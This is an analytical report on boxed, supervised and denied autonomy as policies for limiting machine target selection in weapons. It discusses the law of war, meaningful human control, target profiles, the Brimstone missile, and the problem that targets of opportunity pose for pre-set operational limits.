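# Boxed, supervised and denied autonomy: three policies for limiting machine targeting in weapon systems

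## Machine targeting and the three policies for limiting it

Some weapons can find and attack a target that no person has chosen. Since 2014, diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva have argued over how far states should allow this, and lawyers, campaigners and military planners have proposed rival ways of limiting it. Three proposals recur. Boxed autonomy lets a weapon select and attack targets only within limits that people set beforehand: a fixed period, a bounded area and a description of the permitted targets. Supervised autonomy lets the weapon select and attack targets while a person watches and can stop it. Denied autonomy forbids machine selection and attack altogether. The names come from Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2020 review, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*.

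### From finding an object to striking it

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles an area looking for a target and then dives on it. A crew might launch one towards an area where it expects enemy radars. The launch is the weapon's activation, when a person switches on or releases a weapon and hands target selection to it. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the steps that follow across existing weapons. A sensor picks up a signal, and software checks whether it matches any in a library of stored signatures, a step called identification. The weapon tracks the source of a matching signal, and if several sources match, it ranks them by criteria that people fixed in advance. It then chooses one object to hit, which is selection, and dives on it, which is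 engagement.

The matching is cruder than the vocabulary suggests. A weapon's target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that it treats as a permitted target. For a tank, the profile may be just a shape and a height. Missiles are identified by their speed or radio emissions, and submarines by their sound. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the principle behind this matching had not changed since the 1970s, and that false detections rose sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background.

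The dispute over machine targeting is about selection and engagement, because in these two steps a person or machine decides to strike a particular object and then releases the force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls these steps the "critical functions". Hardly anyone objects to a machine that detects or tracks.

Selection is harder to define than engagement because a commander always chooses something. Suppose an officer finds a line of enemy tanks and fires a salvo of guided missiles that coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Although each missile picks its own tank, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute the choice to the officer, who had already identified those particular tanks. An officer who sends a weapon to look for any tank in an area has chosen only a category, and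 the machine selects the target. The chair of the UN expert group on these weapons made much the same distinction in September 2026. According to an automatic UN transcript of the session, the chair contrasted a formation that the attacking personnel have themselves identified with a class of objects from which the system picks.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The US Department of Defense currently defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). No definition is universally accepted, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) identifies this one as the most cited. The ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that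 wants a ban, use nearly the same definition, so the leading military power and its critics more or less agree on what they are arguing about.

The formula classifies a weapon by what it can do, without reference to artificial intelligence, learning or unpredictable behaviour. A weapon stays in the category even if a human can veto its attacks. The US wording expressly includes operator-supervised systems, because such a weapon will attack unless somebody stops it.

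The definition already covers weapons that armies own. These include Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming rockets and shells, and the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that can search an assigned area for enemy radars for up to nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini think even landmines arguably qualify, though the US directive excludes mines. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 154 military systems in which a machine carried out at least some of the targeting steps. In 50 of them, the software only advised a person, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could engage targets with no direct human involvement, and most of these protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Crews generally supervised these defensive systems and used the automatic mode only when an attack left no time for a human response. Loitering weapons were the only offensive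 type the survey found that could engage targets without direct human involvement. The count dates from 2017, so it doesn't describe present arsenals.

Britain's Ministry of Defence instead reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". No existing weapon can do this, so under that definition there would be nothing yet to regulate. The US formula is too broad, because it puts Iron Dome, which targets rockets in flight, in the same class as a munition that searches for targets for hours over land where civilians live. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the formula as a necessary but not sufficient condition for the kind of autonomy that ought to worry people. That seems right, so in the rest of this report, calling a weapon autonomous is not in itself an objection to it.

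The UN group's draft once described these weapons as able to "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from a disarmament group that follows the talks, records a long dispute among governments in 2025 over whether to add "identify". The concern was that if a weapon had to perform all three functions to count, one that performed only two might be excluded. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft as of that December, restored "identify", and the chair added a paragraph meant to ease this concern, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. In September 2026 the chair also put on record that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Neither the draft nor the chair's statement is binding. In November, American and Russian opposition kept the states from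 agreeing to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Three duties in the law of war

Whether a person or a machine selects the target, the attack must comply with international humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight. Three of its duties, set out in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, matter here.

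Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at what is military. They also may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action. An object's status can change within hours. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops but is a civilian object again afterwards, even though it looks the same throughout.

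Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm attackers expect is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Attackers must weigh two unlike things, and no sensor reading can supply the answer. The remaining duty, precautions in attack, requires attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians. They must check what they are about to hit, choose means that do less damage, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

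The target-recognition software that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed meets the duty of distinction only in that it ignores whatever doesn't match its target profile. Armed robotic sentries could detect a human being but could not tell whether that person was a soldier. The only system the survey found that could recognise arms raised in surrender was a South Korean sentry, since retired. Existing weapons also could not detect civilians near the target, information needed to assess proportionality and take precautions. People therefore have to make these judgements, either before activation or while the weapon is operating, and the three policies differ largely over the timing.

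### What human control is for

In 2013 a British organisation called Article 36 began to argue for "meaningful human control", the standard that human control over attacks must be real and not nominal. The phrase caught on because nobody had settled what it meant, so nearly everyone could endorse it. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to define it by asking what human control is supposed to achieve, and they identify three purposes.

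One is to stop failures from harming civilians. They call the person who does this a "fail-safe actor". The case for it rests on the way machines go wrong. In deliberate attempts to fool them, image-recognition systems have taken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes that a person at the screen would catch at once. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots, which feel neither fear nor anger, might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Perhaps they will. But a machine with a better average record can still make a gross error in a particular case, and so Amoroso and Tamburrini want somebody in a position to prevent it. (Whether that somebody actually would is a separate matter, and an empirical one.)

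Human control also has to keep someone answerable, a role Amoroso and Tamburrini call the "accountability attractor". Criminal law generally punishes a war crime only where the accused acted with intent or knowledge. If a weapon strikes a school for reasons that nobody foresaw, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may all truthfully plead ignorance. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that the problem goes away if commanders use such weapons only where they can establish that the attack will be permissible, because a commander who uses one elsewhere is plainly to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this assumes the commander can predict how the weapon will behave at that place and time, which they argue no commander can do with confidence in a crowded and fast-changing battle. Both sides would hold the commander responsible where the weapon's behaviour is foreseeable,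 but they disagree about how often it is.

The remaining job, which the paper gives to a "moral agency enactor", is to leave decisions about life to moral agents. The argument is that human dignity, including an enemy soldier's, requires a being capable of moral judgement to decide whether a person dies. Burri disagrees, saying that a machine that kills a combatant shows no more disrespect than a lion that kills its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. Unlike the other two jobs, this one cannot be done by better engineering, because even a weapon that never made a mistake would not meet the requirement. Since the argument concerns killing people, it has little force against a gun that shoots at rockets. Anyone who finds it unpersuasive will demand less of the three policies.

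### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini compare the policies using a scale from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and an early opponent of autonomous weapons. Higher levels on the scale mean less human control, and Amoroso and Tamburrini slightly alter the top two.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves selection and the start of the attack to the person | Selects the target and starts the attack | Denied autonomy |
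| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | Denied autonomy |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack | None of the three |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Watches, and can override or abort | Supervised autonomy |
| 5 | Selects and attacks on goals set at activation | Takes no further part | Boxed autonomy |

Level 3 fits none of the three policies. A weapon at this level selects a target but cannot attack until a person approves. By the usual definition it is therefore not an autonomous weapon system, so neither boxed nor supervised autonomy describes it, but denied autonomy forbids it because the machine does the selecting. At level 2, a person picks from a set of candidates instead of approving or rejecting the machine's pick. Amoroso and Tamburrini remark that the debate has seldom discussed level 3. Human Rights Watch's phrase "human in the loop" does not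 distinguish it from levels 1 and 2, because the phrase covers any weapon that needs a human command before it uses force. "On the loop" corresponds to level 4 and "out of the loop" to level 5.

Amoroso and Tamburrini named the three policies but drew the ideas from others. Their notes in *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems* trace boxed autonomy to a 2019 report by an international panel of researchers and a 2015 report by two Dutch advisory bodies. The Dutch government endorsed the advisory bodies' recommendations on this point. Denied autonomy comes from the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, and supervised autonomy from the 2012 version of the US directive. Governments seldom use these names. In Geneva they negotiate over "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is broad enough to cover any of the policies or a mixture of them.

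Mixtures of the policies are common, and the scale represents them poorly. It lists box and supervisor as separate levels, but a military can use both, because a box limits where, when and against what a weapon may act, while a supervisor can interrupt it as it acts. A gun that defends a ship against missiles, for example, fires only at a narrow class of objects close to the ship, and a crew monitors it the whole time. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) likewise calls for limits of time and area on engagements and makes separate provision for operator-supervised weapons. The scale also does not account for the size of the box. A munition that searches for nine hours and one that searches for two minutes over empty sea are both at level 5, although the officer who launches the second knows far better what it will hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini nevertheless treat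 the three policies as rival candidates for a single rule to govern every weapon in every use, and they conclude that none of them can be that rule.

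## How an operational box limits a weapon

Under boxed autonomy, people make their decisions before they activate the weapon. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers that followed the UN talks, described it to the diplomats in 2019 as constraints in time and space on a weapon with autonomous functions. An operational box also has a third limit, a description of the permitted targets, which every weapon that finds its own targets needs to work.

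### A mission from planning to shutdown

Suppose a headquarters expects enemy tanks to cross an empty plain at dawn, and has a loitering munition that can recognise tanks. The staff first study the plain. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine officer and legal scholar, describes NATO's process for this in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*. Planners consider where and when civilians move, the direction of attack and how the munition's fragments will spread, among much else. They then set limits on the munition, which here might be forty minutes, a rectangle of eight kilometres by five, and a target profile based on the heat and shape of a tank.

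Next, a commander has to judge whether the attack will be lawful. Roorda thinks this requires knowing the current situation, how it might change before the weapon strikes, how the weapon behaves, how accurate the intelligence is, and which rules apply. A commander who isn't convinced must postpone the attack, cancel it or tighten the plan. The staff can shrink the area, shorten the period or choose a type of target that doesn't resemble anything civilian nearby. They can also cordon off the plain or warn people to leave. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats this control over the environment as a separate kind of human control, because it makes the weapon safer to use without changing the weapon.

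Roorda's "point of no return" is the moment after which nobody can influence the direct effects of an attack. A sniper reaches it on pulling the trigger. A cruise missile that a crew can reprogramme in flight reaches it some time after launch. A munition that looks for tanks on its own reaches it at launch, even if it finds no tank for half an hour.

From then on the munition works alone, searching the rectangle and diving if something matches the profile. If the forty minutes run out first, it destroys itself or flies home. The staff then try to work out what it hit. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) expects many such strikes to go unobserved, which would make the damage hard to assess.

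The box narrows where and when the munition can strike, but the commander in this example still does not know in advance which tank it will hit, or exactly where or when. Boulanin and colleagues regard this uncertainty as the core problem with autonomous weapons. In a 2019 paper, *Target profiles*, Richard Moyes of Article 36 explains the problem by comparison with artillery. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when" that a person has chosen, whereas a weapon that responds to its sensors applies force to a "what".

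### The period and the boundary

The time limit keeps the weapon from attacking after the planners' information is out of date. A clock enforces the limit by disarming or destroying the munition. If the clock fails, the flight still ends when the fuel or battery runs out. This backup is imperfect because the warhead may remain live on the ground, and the munition may be able to fly for hours when the planners wanted a limit of forty minutes. Ordinary anti-personnel land mines have no time limit. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, attributes more than 23,000 deaths in Afghanistan since 1979 to the more than 600,000 mines that Soviet forces laid there.

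The boundary keeps the weapon away from towns, busy roads and friendly troops, and the weapon's navigation system enforces it. A munition can fix its position from satellite signals, from inertial sensors that add up its own movements, or from both. An enemy can jam or fake the satellite signals, and the inertial estimate drifts during flight. If the position estimate is wrong by two kilometres, the munition can attack two kilometres outside the boundary while its navigation system still places it inside. Fuel sets a second, cruder limit. At 100 kilometres an hour, a munition with half an hour of fuel cannot hit anything more than about 50 kilometres from its launcher.

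Even with perfect navigation, the boundary of the box confines only the weapon. Fragments can cross it, and so can a tank after the munition has begun its dive. For a drone swarm that protects troops, Deveraux suggests two zones, one where the drones may fly and another where they may scan and attack.

The effects of period and area also multiply. Suppose civilian lorries drive into an area at a steady rate on each road. With twice as many roads and twice as much time, about four times as many lorries will come within the weapon's reach. The history of two American weapons fits this pattern. In 2003 the US Army fired shells called Sense and Destroy Armor in Iraq. Each shell released two small munitions on parachutes, each scanning a circle about 150 metres across for vehicles. By Deveraux's account the shells destroyed nearly 50 enemy vehicles, and a general called the weapon "a keeper".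 The powered version of the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition was meant to search a broad area for mobile targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Deveraux quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as saying that officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or mission duration grew.

### What a target profile describes

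The profile is meant to exclude everything that people don't want to hit. A sensor and its matching software enforce it by checking a physical measurement. The simplest example is a land mine. According to Article 36, a typical anti-personnel mine explodes when something heavier than about 10 kilograms presses on it, and an anti-vehicle mine needs about 150 kilograms. The anti-personnel mine is meant for soldiers, but it responds only to weight, so a child or a goat can also set it off.

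A profile can go wrong in several ways. The sensor may misread an object, so that a tractor produces the pattern of a tank. It may miss a real tank that is half hidden, and a narrower profile makes this more likely. Or the weapon may work as designed and still hit an unlawful target, because the target matches the profile. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If a commander uses it against armoured vehicles where civilians also drive, civilian cars will match the profile too, and the weapon may strike one.

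This last kind of error would remain even with a perfect sensor. Whether an object is a lawful target depends on its use, its purpose and what its destruction would achieve. A tank whose crew is trying to surrender has the same heat and shape as one that is about to fire. Readings of heat, weight or sound cannot establish an object's legal status, so human planners have to predict beforehand that everything matching the profile inside the box during the set period will be a lawful target. They also have to predict that no lawful target will be so close to civilians that an attack would do them excessive harm.

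A crude profile can therefore be acceptable in the right place. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, a Cold War weapon that rested on the seabed, released a torpedo when it heard a submarine and ignored surface ships. Almost nothing civilian sounds like a submarine, so M was probably close to L. Deveraux proposes a rule that would let loitering munitions above an enemy supply route attack any group of three or more vehicles, or any bulk fuel carrier. It is harder to say that M would be close to L under this rule, because three lorries full of flour would match the profile. Deveraux would confine the munitions to a road that enemy forces must use, but that helps only if civilians don't use it as well.

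Because people have to make these predictions, they need to know what the profile is. Article 36 proposes a ban on weapons that could change their own profiles after activation, weapons whose profiles users cannot effectively understand, and profiles that represent people. A weapon that rewrote its own profile would be changing the most important limit the commander had approved.

### The case for putting control in the planning

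The Dutch advisory bodies argued in their 2015 report that people can exercise meaningful human control in what came to be called the "wider loop". The narrow loop covers the steps from a sensor reading to a strike, which the machine carries out alone in a boxed mission. The wider loop also includes the earlier choices of aim, target and weapon. On this view, commanders who make those choices properly have met the standard of meaningful human control before the weapon is launched.

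Roorda gives the argument in most detail. NATO's targeting process has six phases, in which staff work out what the commander wants to achieve, choose and check the targets, compare the available weapons, assign one, plan and carry out the attack, and assess the result, considering the law throughout. Roorda argues that no rule requires the weapon itself to tell a soldier from a civilian or weigh civilian harm against military gain, so critics of autonomous weapons are asking the wrong question when they ask, as they usually do, whether software could ever do either. The result must be lawful, but either the sensor or the plan can secure that. A weapon that is poor at telling targets apart may therefore be legal over a stretch of desert that holds only tanks.

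The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in a 2018 essay for the ICRC's law and policy blog, likewise looks for control across the targeting process rather than in whoever releases the weapon. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, reached much the same view and complained that the Geneva talks often ignored how forces actually use weapons. The philosopher Nathan Wood adds that limits set in advance keep responsibility clear, because identifiable people chose them. A box also needs no radio link, so it still works where the enemy jams communications.

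The argument is good, and I think nobody has refuted its central legal claim, that the law doesn't require a machine to make legal judgements. But the argument shows only that planning can be enough with good enough predictions, and supporters of the wider loop say less about how good the predictions are.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the Dutch position for targets that are known in advance and that planners can map with reasonable certainty, but find it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity. They also object that it leaves the weapon with "unrestrained autonomy after deployment". That description is too strong for a munition limited to forty minutes over an empty plain, but it is fair to the Dutch formula as they describe it, which requires human control at the planning stage and sets no maximum size for the box.

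NATO's own procedure also supports Roorda's argument less than it first appears to. When staff know a target only by its category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, they gather more information about the individual vehicle before anyone attacks it. A boxed weapon attacks the vehicle without that step.

iPRAW adds a caution about what a box can achieve. The limits may reduce the harm from a weapon's behaviour, the panel told the diplomats, but they do not make the weapon itself more predictable. A munition that mistakes one tractor in fifty for a tank will do so inside any box, and a smaller box only means that it meets fewer tractors. Roorda reaches a similar point from the other direction. The more sophisticated a weapon is, the less its commander may understand how it will react, and so the more tightly a careful commander will confine it. The panel did not regard the box as sufficient,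 either. Its idea of human control includes an operator who follows the situation during the attack and has some means to intervene.

### How tight the box has to be

Adam Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, offers a way to decide whether a particular box is tight enough. Cook considers "meaningful human control" useless as a standard until somebody says what it demands, and proposes a test with three factors. Time is the longest interval between the loss of direct human control and a possible strike. Geography covers the size of the area and what is in it, so that a large stretch of open sea may score better than a few city blocks. Discernment is how well the weapon can tell its proper targets from everything else, and how much it must establish before it attacks. Cook applies the test to three systems:

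| System | Time | Geography | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel land mine | Virtually unlimited | A few feet for each mine, but armies lay them across large areas | Almost none |
| AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile | Several minutes | Within about 100 km of launch, high in the air | Tracks only the designated target |
| ACTUV, a planned unmanned vessel for hunting submarines | Up to 90 days | Possibly huge stretches of ocean | Unknown when Cook wrote |

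A reviewer weighs the factors together, and a weapon that does badly on one or two must do very well on the rest. Mines in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, where civilians cannot go, do better than mines in a field. ACTUV would do better if it had to contact an operator regularly, patrolled a smaller area or had a narrower profile. Cook sets no scores or weights, and concedes that states would exploit the grey area this leaves. He replies that the proportionality rule is just as loose and that lawyers apply it anyway.

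The bigger problem is letting any factor make up for any other. A commander can check the period with a clock and the area with a map, but must largely trust the weapon's testers about its discernment. It seems reasonable to accept a crude sensor when the period is short and the area is empty, but a sophisticated sensor is a much weaker reason to let a weapon operate for ninety days at sea.

Where Cook asks whether the box is tight enough, Deveraux asks who may draw it. US policy already requires limits on time and area, but Deveraux finds that it gives commanders little guidance on using the weapons, and that the word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times. His framework has four parts:

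- **Certification** means that the people who plan these attacks must train for them and hold a recognised qualification.
- **Authority** settles which commander may release which weapon. A division might control weapons that go deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion controls less contentious ones.
- **Restrictions** are the box itself. Staff would complete a checklist of flight paths, engagement areas and the time a weapon may operate without human contact, and would narrow the list of targets for each phase of an operation.
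- **Accountability** requires an investigation when a weapon hits the wrong thing, and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation.

These proposals are sensible, and the first two fill a gap, because a box's effectiveness depends on the judgement of the people who set it. The theory behind them is less convincing. Deveraux wants to redefine "the loop" to include a weapon's design and planning, so that no weapon could count as outside human control. But this definition would count a weapon as under control even if its use was planned carelessly, so it does less than the checklist to distinguish careless plans from careful ones.

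### Brimstone inside and outside the box

Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft fire at vehicles, shows where a box stops being useful. According to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*, engineers designed it during the Cold War to attack armoured formations. It entered service in 2005. In its "indirect" mode, as the RAF describes it in Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile*, a crew launches it when the targets are not visible from the aircraft. The missile then searches for them with its own radar.

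The box for this search consists mainly of distances. A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists the launch data as a target position, the points at which the missile starts searching, stops searching and self-destructs, and a mode of attack. Setting a starting point lets the missile fly over friendly troops before it looks for targets. The stopping point limits the search in time as well as distance, because the missile flies at up to about 450 metres a second and would cover a ten-kilometre search in a little over twenty seconds. This box is very tight by Cook's first factor.

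In direct mode, the pilot picks out the target with a sight on the aircraft. Later versions can also follow a laser that a person points at a particular vehicle or building. In both cases the missile steers itself towards an object that somebody has chosen. In indirect mode, the crew chooses only an area and a kind of vehicle. Amoroso and Tamburrini presumably mean this mode when they say that Brimstone is an autonomous weapon in one of its modes.

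The usual account is that British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, the orders that govern when forces may fire, required a person in the loop and so ruled out the original missile. FlightGlobal (2008) supports most of this account but doesn't mention rules of engagement. It reported that the fire-and-forget mode had "posed a challenge to military planners", and that the RAF was paying for a new seeker with a "man-in-the-loop" function to reduce targeting errors and harm to bystanders. *Brimstone* (2017), a data sheet from the manufacturer, MBDA, advertises an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement" but doesn't name Afghanistan. The account is therefore plausible and partly corroborated, but neither document quotes the rules.

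CSIS, a Washington research institute, dates the urgent request for the laser seeker to 2007, while Army Technology dates it to May 2008. Either way, the RAF ordered the change before its Tornado aircraft, which carried the missile, moved to Kandahar in 2009. So the RAF judged the autonomous mode unsuitable in advance, not after a bad strike there. Tornados were already flying over Iraq, however, and the RAF Museum dates the missile's first operational use to 2009, four years after it entered service.

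The limits on distance would have worked as well over Afghanistan as over a Cold War battlefield, but the target profile was a problem. Civilians own nothing that looks like a column of tanks, but an insurgent's pickup truck looks like a farmer's, and a radar image cannot show who is driving. A person with a laser could at least use other information to choose one truck. The missile kept its autonomous mode after laser guidance was added. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) lists laser guidance for static targets that show up poorly on radar, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and fire-and-forget for attacks on several targets at once.

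## Targets that a box cannot foresee

A crew firing Brimstone in its indirect mode needs good reason to think that enemy vehicles are in the search area, because the missile cannot loiter and, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, would be wasted if no target were there. Many targets cannot be located beforehand, either because they appear unexpectedly or because they are on a target list but nobody knows where they are. Amoroso and Tamburrini's main criticism of boxed autonomy is that people cannot set sound limits in advance for attacks on such targets.

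### Four kinds of target

Armed forces sort their attacks by how much time they have to plan them. Deliberate targeting means attacking targets that staff knew of and planned for in advance. Dynamic targeting means attacking targets that staff found, or that changed, too late for the normal planning cycle. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's current doctrine, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), its American counterpart, both associate dynamic targeting with the current 24 hours of an operation. (The Joint Chiefs have since updated theirs. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), the Air Force's own targeting manual now incorporates the changes.)

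The American doctrine divides each type of targeting in two, which gives four kinds of target:

| Kind of target | What staff have beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | A target, a plan and a time | A railway bridge that aircraft will bomb at 4 a.m. |
| On-call | A target and a plan, but no time | An air-defence battery that moves between several sites, which a crew will attack when it appears |
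| Unplanned | A known target, but no attack prepared | A missile launcher that intelligence staff have lost track of |
| Unanticipated | Nothing | An armoured vehicle of a type nobody expected in the area |

Scheduled and on-call targets belong to deliberate targeting. Unplanned and unanticipated targets are "targets of opportunity", which forces attack through dynamic targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, an older manual, warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. For example, a bunker that a patrol discovered an hour ago is fixed, but an attack on it today would be dynamic.

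The Joint Chiefs describe an operation in Afghanistan that involved both types. In 2003 a task force chose a target in the Sami Ghar mountains, studied its movements and broadcast radio warnings to keep civilians away. On the night of 16 September, intelligence staff detected the target outside a remote village. The task force assessed the likely damage to the surroundings, and a gunship attacked, killing eight people. That evening a drone also spotted about 25 Taliban fighters leaving down a narrow valley, and staff used the sighting to plan further attacks. The Joint Chiefs don't classify these targets, but the first resembles an on-call target and the fighters a target of opportunity. The operation matters for boxed autonomy because somebody still looked at the first target and its surroundings on the night of the attack, despite all the planning.

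### Two meanings of "unplanned"

Amoroso and Tamburrini use the same terms for targets of opportunity but define them differently. They call a target unanticipated if nobody knows it exists, and unplanned if people cannot locate it beforehand with enough precision.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013), an earlier edition of the American doctrine, gives three reasons why a known target may count as unplanned: nobody nominated it for attack, it was nominated but missed the priority list, or staff did not expect it to be available in that targeting cycle. Uncertainty about the target's position could explain only the third. A bridge that ranks too low to bomb this week is unplanned even though its position is known. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs renamed the category "unscheduled", which describes such a bridge more accurately. The Joint Chiefs' definition of an unanticipated target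 is also broader than Amoroso and Tamburrini's, because it includes targets that staff know exist but did not expect in the area, such as a tank regiment they believed to be 300 kilometres away.

NATO's definition is closer to Amoroso and Tamburrini's. It describes dynamic targets as ones that staff did not detect, locate or select in time, and adds unexpected targets as another case. In his chapter in the Williams and Scharre volume, Mark Roorda summarises an older NATO edition in similar terms. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite that chapter, so they may have taken the distinction from it.

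Their criticism therefore applies only to those unplanned targets, in the American sense, whose position or surroundings are uncertain. If the bridge suddenly becomes important, staff already know where it is and can aim a weapon straight at it.

In another respect, the criticism applies more widely than Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest. They accept a box for many cases of deliberate targeting, but deliberate targeting includes on-call targets, and staff may not know when or where they will find one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cite mobile ballistic missiles as an example of targets that are "known but not located". The Joint Chiefs call for detailed planning against such targets, yet still expect forces to attack them dynamically. The criticism applies here too, because even a thorough plan doesn't contain the launcher's position.

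### The argument step by step

The criticism has four steps:

1. Under boxed autonomy, people make all their judgements about an attack before activation.
2. To judge whether an attack is lawful, people need certain facts about the target and its surroundings at the time of the attack.
3. With a target of opportunity, some of those facts emerge only after activation.
4. A box that leaves such a target out therefore makes the weapon miss it, and a box wide enough to take it in lets the weapon attack in circumstances that nobody assessed.

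The first step describes the policy. The dispute is about how to read the second. The strict reading requires somebody to examine each individual target and its surroundings before the attack. The loose reading requires somebody to know enough to be confident that every attack the box permits will be lawful, even if they don't know which object the weapon will hit. Roorda's legal argument supports the loose reading.

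Amoroso and Tamburrini can also make their case on the loose reading. They borrow the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's account of control, which says that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without the order. They add that the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the commander's picture of it. That confidence falls as the picture becomes less complete, and with a target of opportunity the picture is incomplete from the start.

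A commander needs to know a missing fact about a target only if it could change whether the attack is lawful. For example, the commander needs to know the target's position if an attack would be lawful in one valley and unlawful in the next, but not if it would be lawful wherever the target turned out to be. The doctrine's four categories don't determine which missing facts could change the legal answer.

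### A launcher somewhere in 5,000 square kilometres

Suppose a drone crew sees a missile launcher on a lorry and then loses it under cloud. An hour later, staff have a loitering munition ready. They know the type of launcher and have a good target profile for it. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could now be anywhere within 40 kilometres of the sighting, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. A box of eight kilometres by five covers less than 1 per cent of that area. If the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, a munition confined to the box will almost certainly not find it. Knowing the road network would improve the odds, but another hour's delay would quadruple the area.

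Militaries have a strong reason to draw a wide box instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask planners to estimate a target's "dwell time", how long it will stay in one place, and its "identifiable time", how long it remains recognisable as a threat before it blends in with other objects. A launcher might stop, raise its missile, fire and drive off under a tarpaulin within twenty minutes. An aircraft half an hour away would arrive too late, but a munition already overhead might hit it.

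So the staff extend the box to the whole circle, which contains, say, a hundred villages. The munition may find the right launcher, but the attack could still be unlawful because the launcher is beside a clinic. NATO treats positive identification of a target as having two components, function and location. The profile helps establish function, and the munition can calculate the location, but nobody has considered what else is there.

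The duty to take precautions applies even when a target is so dangerous that attacking it would be proportionate almost anywhere, as a commander might argue about a launcher preparing to fire at a city. American doctrine allows something similar, in that a joint force commander may accept a higher risk for certain urgent targets wherever they appear in the area of operations. But if the launcher is going to leave the village in five minutes, waiting could spare everyone who lives there, and a weapon that has only a period, an area and a profile has no instruction to wait.

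As a middle option, staff could keep the wide boundary but cut a hole in it around each village and each site on the no-strike list, NATO's register of protected objects. A hundred holes with a radius of one kilometre would prevent many of the worst attacks and remove only about 314 square kilometres, or 6 per cent of the circle. The holes would become less useful once launcher crews learned to park in villages, and they would not protect isolated farms or people on the roads. Larger holes would protect more people but let more launchers escape, so in populated country staff are unlikely to eliminate both dangers.

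### A vehicle nobody thought of

Extending the area does not help a munition recognize an unfamiliar type of vehicle. If the enemy brings up a new tracked vehicle that carries jamming equipment, and the munition's library contains nothing like it, the munition flies past. To target it, staff would have had to broaden the profile beforehand, perhaps to any tracked vehicle above a certain size. That profile would also include bulldozers, some combine harvesters and the army's tracked ambulances, which the law protects.

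A box can cover targets that nobody expected to be there. If tanks that nobody knew about drive onto an empty plain, a munition programmed to detect tanks will recognise them, and the commander has already judged that attacks on tanks there are lawful. The box covers these tanks even though they are unanticipated targets by Amoroso and Tamburrini's definition. It cannot cover a kind of object that the planners never considered, unless the target profile is so broad that it matches the object by accident.

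A boxed weapon skips the work that people do when they handle an unanticipated target. People first find out what the target is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require an evaluation to decide whether and when to attack it, and NATO expects staff to finish developing and validating the target and to give it a priority.

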